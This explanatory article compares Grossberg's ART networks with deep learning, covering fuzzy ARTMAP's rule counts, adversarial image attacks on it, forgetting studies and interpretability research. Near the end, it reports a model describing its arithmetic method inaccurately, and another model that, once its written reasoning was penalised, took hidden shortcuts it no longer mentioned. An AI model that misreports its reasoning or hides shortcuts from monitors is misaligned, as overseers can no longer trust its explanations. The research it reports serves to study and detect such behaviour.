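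Cairns and colleagues trained fuzzy ARTMAP in a single pass through several sets of images, with vigilance at 0.9. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, it classified 94.9% of the test images correctly but formed about 56,000 categories from 60,000 training images, almost one per image. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, it reached 80.7% with about 57,000 categories from the same number of training images.

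That is nearly one category per picture. Most of the rules therefore just test whether a new picture resembles one particular training picture, and with 784 conditions in each rule, there are about 44 million conditions to read. If pruning worked as well here as it did for diabetes, it would still leave nearly 19,000 rules. Lower vigilance would mean fewer rules, and Cairns and colleagues chose 0.9 for the best overall resistance to attack, not because the digits require it. But they also found that vigilance below 0.5 gave poor accuracy, so on these pictures a user cannot simply lower vigilance until the rules are few enough to read.

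### Altered images and visible failures

Cairns and colleagues also altered test images to make the network misclassify them. Depending on the data set, this worked for 89% to 100% of the images that the network had first classified correctly. The conditions favoured the attacker, who had full access to the network and could change every pixel by up to 35% of the range from black to white.

With a limit of 30%, the MNIST network still got 31.7% of the altered images right. When the attacker developed the changes on a different network, the attack's success rate at the 35% limit was 18% on MNIST, 41% on Fashion-MNIST and 12% on a set of handwritten letters, but 97% on USPS, a smaller set of digits. So fuzzy ARTMAP can also be "easy to fool", as the editors of Grossberg's collection said deep learning was. Cairns and colleagues did not test a deep network in the same way, so their results don't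 show which is easier to fool.

The same study gives the best recent evidence that visible categories are useful. When the researchers trained the USPS network further on altered images, they could measure how far apart the categories for different digits were. The smallest separation fell by 78%, while the number of categories rose from 6,058 to 11,434. The accuracy figures and the number of categories would not have shown that some categories for different digits were getting much closer together.

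They did not manage to fix this fault, however. They tried a rule that creates a new category whenever stretching an old one would cause too much overlap. At the recommended settings, the rule rejected every stretch, so the network did no better than with ordinary training on altered images. Training on mild changes first and then on stronger ones helped. On Fashion-MNIST, this schedule raised accuracy under 30% changes from 0.9% to 23.0%, but the number of categories grew to 121,000.

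They also found a problem with the match score, which the cautious mushroom network used to decide when to give no answer. In the original USPS network, altered images matched their categories slightly less well than clean ones (0.987 against 0.997), so a low score was a useful warning. After further training on altered images that had fooled the network, the order reversed, to 0.983 for altered images and 0.968 for clean ones. A detector that relied on the score went from better than chance to worse. Anyone can read the score off the network, but a user who still treated a high score as a sign of safety would now be wrong more often than right.

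### Deep ARTMAP

One response to the excess of categories is to stop giving ART raw pixels. In Deep ARTMAP, Melton and colleagues connect several ART networks in a chain, and each network receives its own transformation of the data. Every category at one level divides into finer categories at the next. In their example, the word "bird" covers many photographs of birds, and each photograph goes with several recordings of birdsong.

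Deep ARTMAP was published in 2025 with working software but no benchmark results, so it is too early to say whether the design improves accuracy or reduces the number of rules. Its developers warn that the choice and order of the transformations strongly affect the categories, and that finding a useful arrangement may take repeated experiments. Deep ARTMAP does not learn the transformations itself. If a user takes them from a deep network, the rules will be about that network's features, which will still need to be explained.

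## How was the article received, and how have its charges against deep learning held up?

By 22 February 2026, the journal had counted 33,730 views of Grossberg's article and 78 citations, or about 14 citations a year. Grossberg announced the article in July 2020 in a post titled *Explainable AI* on Comp-neuro, a mailing list for computational neuroscientists, and nobody else posted in the thread.

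In their closing editorial, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2021), the collection's editors, Krichmar, Olds and colleagues, gave the article two sentences. They wrote that Grossberg reviews the large body of work on ART and shows how it can explain brain phenomena from movement to emotion. They repeated the complaint that deep learning is a black box but did not recommend ART as a replacement or mention Grossberg's claim that it solves catastrophic forgetting. Where they discussed forgetting, they credited another paper in the collection, which used statistical tests to estimate predictive models.

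The charges reached more people in January 2022, when Kathy Pretz wrote about Grossberg's book *Conscious Mind, Resonant Brain* for IEEE Spectrum, the engineering association's magazine. Eponymous Pickle's *Deep Learning Can’t be Trusted* (2022) reprints much of her article. Pretz repeated his warning that an arbitrary part of a network's memory can suddenly collapse, and wrote that using deep learning for life-or-death applications might be risky. She also wrote that a typical deep learning program cannot do more than one task well, which was already a poor description of the leading systems. OpenAI's GPT-3 had been translating, summarising and answering questions with a single set of weights since 2020.

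A commenter on Slashdot's *Deep Learning Can't Be Trusted, Brain Modeling Pioneer Says* objected that Grossberg was promoting his own theory and would have a stronger case once software based on it did something useful. Grossberg was promoting his own theory, but the commenter overlooked Boeing's parts-retrieval system, which was based on it.

### "I would never claim that"

In October 2024, after John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics, Grossberg (2024) repeated the charges in a post to the Comp-neuro mailing list titled *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*. He wrote that nobody should ever use backpropagation in financial or medical applications, and he called ART a "universal" solution to the problem of autonomous error correction in a changing world.

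The neuroscientist Sara Solla asked why machine learning still has unsolved problems if ART solves all problems. Grossberg answered, "I would never claim that", and added that science is never done. His answer is consistent with his post, which claimed a universal solution to one problem, correcting errors in a changing world. But that problem is very broad, and Solla's question is harder to answer if it is narrowed to why so many engineers who face it use something other than ART.

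Grossberg (2025) gives a partial answer in *Neural network models of autonomous adaptive intelligence and artificial general intelligence*. He attributes deep learning's success partly to huge databases and fast computers, but primarily to "model-independent problems", which any reasonable model can handle. If he is right, an ART system should also be able to translate texts and write programs. The ART applications he lists, such as classifying sonar signals and retrieving aircraft designs, are much narrower.

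The same article discusses large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Grossberg denies that they are intelligent or pursue goals of their own. He argues that they heap together text from the internet and so do not understand what they produce. A child, by contrast, learns words along with the things they describe. In his alternative, ChatSOME (for "Self-Organizing MEaning"), a child who watches her mother throw a ball stores the events she sees in one working memory and the sentence she hears in another. She learns a category for each sequence and links the two in both directions, so that the sight and the sentence can later call up each other. Further links connect both to emotions. Grossberg explains the design in words and cites earlier papers for simulations of its parts. He reports no test of the whole system on language.

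As evidence against language models, he cites a 2025 study in which models averaged less than 5% on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. That evidence is now out of date. In December 2026, the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* that Anthropic had posted a proof by one of its models that settles the problem, a question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. Grossberg's point about meaning is separate, since a model can prove theorems without connecting the word "ball" to anything it has seen or felt.

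### What deep networks still forget

Networks trained with ordinary backpropagation still forget badly when training moves from one kind of data to another. Barari, Kim and MacLellan (2025), in *Explaining Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting Through Incremental Concept Formation*, trained small networks on ten batches of handwritten digits. One digit appeared only in the first two batches. By the end, the networks' accuracy on that digit was close to zero. Mixing 1,000 stored examples into each new batch slowed the decline but did not stop it.

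Their own system, Cobweb/4V, lost accuracy only gradually. Like an ART network, it sorts inputs into concepts, but it arranges them in a tree, and each new image changes only the concepts along one path. So the experiment supports Grossberg's general view that a system remembers better if new learning doesn't change unrelated memories, but it doesn't show that ART is the best way to do this.

Large language models do much better than these small networks, at least under the training that companies use. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 models with their earlier versions on 12 public benchmarks. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before further training but incorrectly afterwards, because gains on other questions can hide these losses in an average score.

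Some of those changes are only luck. If a question has $k$ options and the model guesses when it doesn't know, the share of questions that should flip from right to wrong by chance is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

where $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after training. Suppose a model's accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%. Its 20% of wrong answers imply that about 6.7% of its answers were lucky guesses, and 30% of those should come out wrong the second time. That makes 2% of all questions, which Harmon and colleagues subtract from the forgetting they observe.

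After this correction they found low to moderate forgetting overall, with larger losses in knowledge and culture, and often substantial gains in mathematics. Larger models tended to forget less. One mathematics model was an exception and forgot a lot in many categories. Some of the apparent forgetting may be a failure to retrieve knowledge the model still has. For example, models specialised for programming sometimes answered a question about a US president and then kept writing code, which made the answer hard to extract.

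These results don't fit Grossberg's picture of a memory that may collapse during any trial. But they come from training recipes that companies had already chosen because they worked, and researchers still struggle to teach one model a series of new skills without making it worse at earlier ones. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, call this a fundamental challenge. In their method, a copy of the model that is shown a worked demonstration acts as the teacher, and the model learns to give similar answers without the demonstration. They report that a model trained this way learned several skills in sequence without losing ability in the earlier ones.

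*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar success for a related method, SDPO, in which the teacher receives feedback on the model's own attempts. When used to train a model on a new task, SDPO gave a better balance of learning and forgetting than GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that rewards whole answers.

Six months later, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, got the opposite result with a longer test. They trained a model on mathematics, science, software tool use and programming, in that order. With SDPO, its mathematics score rose from 32.7% to 56.4% after the first stage, but by the end it had dropped to 34.4%, and the score for tool use was 9.9%. In another version, where the teacher kept moving towards the student, the model's scores collapsed after the third stage and stayed near zero. With GRPO, the model learned more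 slowly, reaching only 44.7% in mathematics at first, but it finished above the original model in every category.

So modern training can still produce the collapse Grossberg describes, and a method that passes a short test may fail a longer one. But GRPO also uses gradients to change shared weights, and here the model kept its earlier skills. Forgetting depends on how far and in what direction the weights move, as well as on whether tasks share them.

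Grossberg also says that the part of the memory that collapses is unpredictable. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze different parts of language models during further training and found that forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings of words that rarely appeared in the new data. Output embeddings are the weights that score each word or word fragment as a possible next one. A small change to the training algorithm removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable, in models of up to 12 billion parameters. Repairing the same weights after training recovered less than 5%, so they have to be protected during training.

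That still leaves a third or more of the forgetting. Peng and Vidal review other remedies in *Mathematics of Continual Learning* (2025), but these also have drawbacks. Replay requires stored examples, and networks that add new units for new tasks keep growing, as ART does when it adds categories.

### Labels, attention and fast activity

The charge that deep learning needs a teacher was already weak in 2020. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word of a text, and the text supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label it. Grossberg did qualify the charge, writing that learning needs a teacher "at least in the algorithm's classical form", and formally the network still compares its output with a target on every trial. But the practical objection to supervised learning was that people had to label the data. Self-supervised training removes most of that work, though people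 still write demonstrations and design rewards for the later stages.

Grossberg's claim that deep networks have no attention was also hard to maintain by 2020, because the transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017 and relies on a mechanism called attention. For each word, a transformer gives every available word a relevance score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. The words therefore compete, since a higher score for one reduces the shares of the others. If three words score 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. If the first word's score rises to 4, its share becomes 94% and the others fall to 5% and 2%, although their own scores have not changed.

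Grossberg now acknowledges that transformers use "a form of attention", but correctly notes that it differs from ART's. In ART, a category sends down a learned expectation, and attention determines what the category can learn. In a transformer, attention determines which information moves forward through the network, but later training can still change the shared weights. Transformers can therefore filter out irrelevant words and still lose what they learned earlier.

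Taken literally, Grossberg's claim that deep networks have no fast activity conflicts with his own diagram. The most charitable reading is that activities in a deep network only produce an output, whereas those in a brain also keep a record of recent events and guide what happens next. This account of deep networks fits a simple image classifier well enough, but not a language model, which can play an invented game by rules given in its prompt without any change to its weights. The activities that the prompt produces serve as a short-term memory. They vanish when the conversation ends, though, and making such knowledge permanent by training brings back the risk of forgetting.

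### Weight transport and the brain

Grossberg raises the problem of weight transport, a common objection to backpropagation as a theory of the brain. In slides for an MIT course, Ajemian lists non-local errors and the need for symmetric weights among several reasons why brains probably do not learn by backpropagation.

Engineers have found ways to train networks without weight transport. Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that a network can learn when its errors travel back through fixed random weights. The forward weights gradually adjust until the random feedback becomes useful. This method works poorly on difficult images. In *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (2019), Akrout and colleagues instead let the backward connections learn their own weights from locally available signals. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their networks learned almost as well as with ordinary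 backpropagation.

That weakens the objection even as a point about brains, although it doesn't show that brains use either method. The objection also has little bearing on reliability, because two networks with identical weights give identical answers regardless of how they were trained. A network that learns without weight transport still stores everything in shared weights, so it can still forget.

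Grossberg quotes Hinton's 2017 remark about throwing backpropagation away, but Hinton no longer sounds as if he wants to do that. He now treats whether the brain uses backpropagation and how well it works in machines as separate questions. In a December 2022 paper, he still called it implausible as a model of how the cortex learns, and proposed an alternative that replaces the backward pass with a second forward one. But in May 2023 he told MIT Technology Review that large language models might have "a much better learning algorithm than us". His reason was that GPT-4 had at most a trillion connections, against about 100 trillion in a brain, yet held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. GPT-4 was also trained on far more text than any person could read, so the comparison is better evidence that backpropagation stores knowledge compactly than that it learns efficiently.

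### Reading a network from the inside

Grossberg's claim that the basis of a deep network's predictions is unknown was close to true of large models in 2020, but researchers can now recover part of that basis. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They built an approximate copy of the network out of features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable idea, and traced how the features affected one another. "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

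This is stronger evidence than the correlations Grossberg accepts for the cells in his MOTIVATOR model, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the answer change as predicted. But the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the copy does not capture everything the original network does. A fuzzy ARTMAP rule, by contrast, is an exact part of the network's computation.

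Asking the model for its reasons would be much easier, but the answer may be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum along one path and working out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can also mislead. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone judging the model by its explanations would have trusted it more as it became less open. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise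 models' written reasoning.

### Does trust need an explanation?

Grossberg's conclusion that unexplained predictions "cannot be trusted" fails for at least one kind of output, proofs that a computer can check. Anthropic's proof about invariant subspaces came from a model whose workings nobody can fully explain. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, the company's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. A proof checker tests every step against fixed rules of logic, wherever the proof came from. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant, but they can do so without looking inside the network.

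Few decisions can be proved correct when they are made. A doctor can't check a prediction that a patient will stay in hospital for nine days until the patient goes home. One Slashdot commenter pointed out that doctors prescribe many drugs even though nobody understands well how they work. They can do this because trials have measured how often those drugs help and harm patients, and a hospital could test a network's predictions in a similar way.

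The comparison also suggests that an explanation is worth having when new cases differ from those used in testing. If a hospital starts to admit much older patients than those in its test, staff who can read the system's rule may see at once that it has never covered anyone over 70. A record of past accuracy will show the problem only after the predictions have begun to go wrong.
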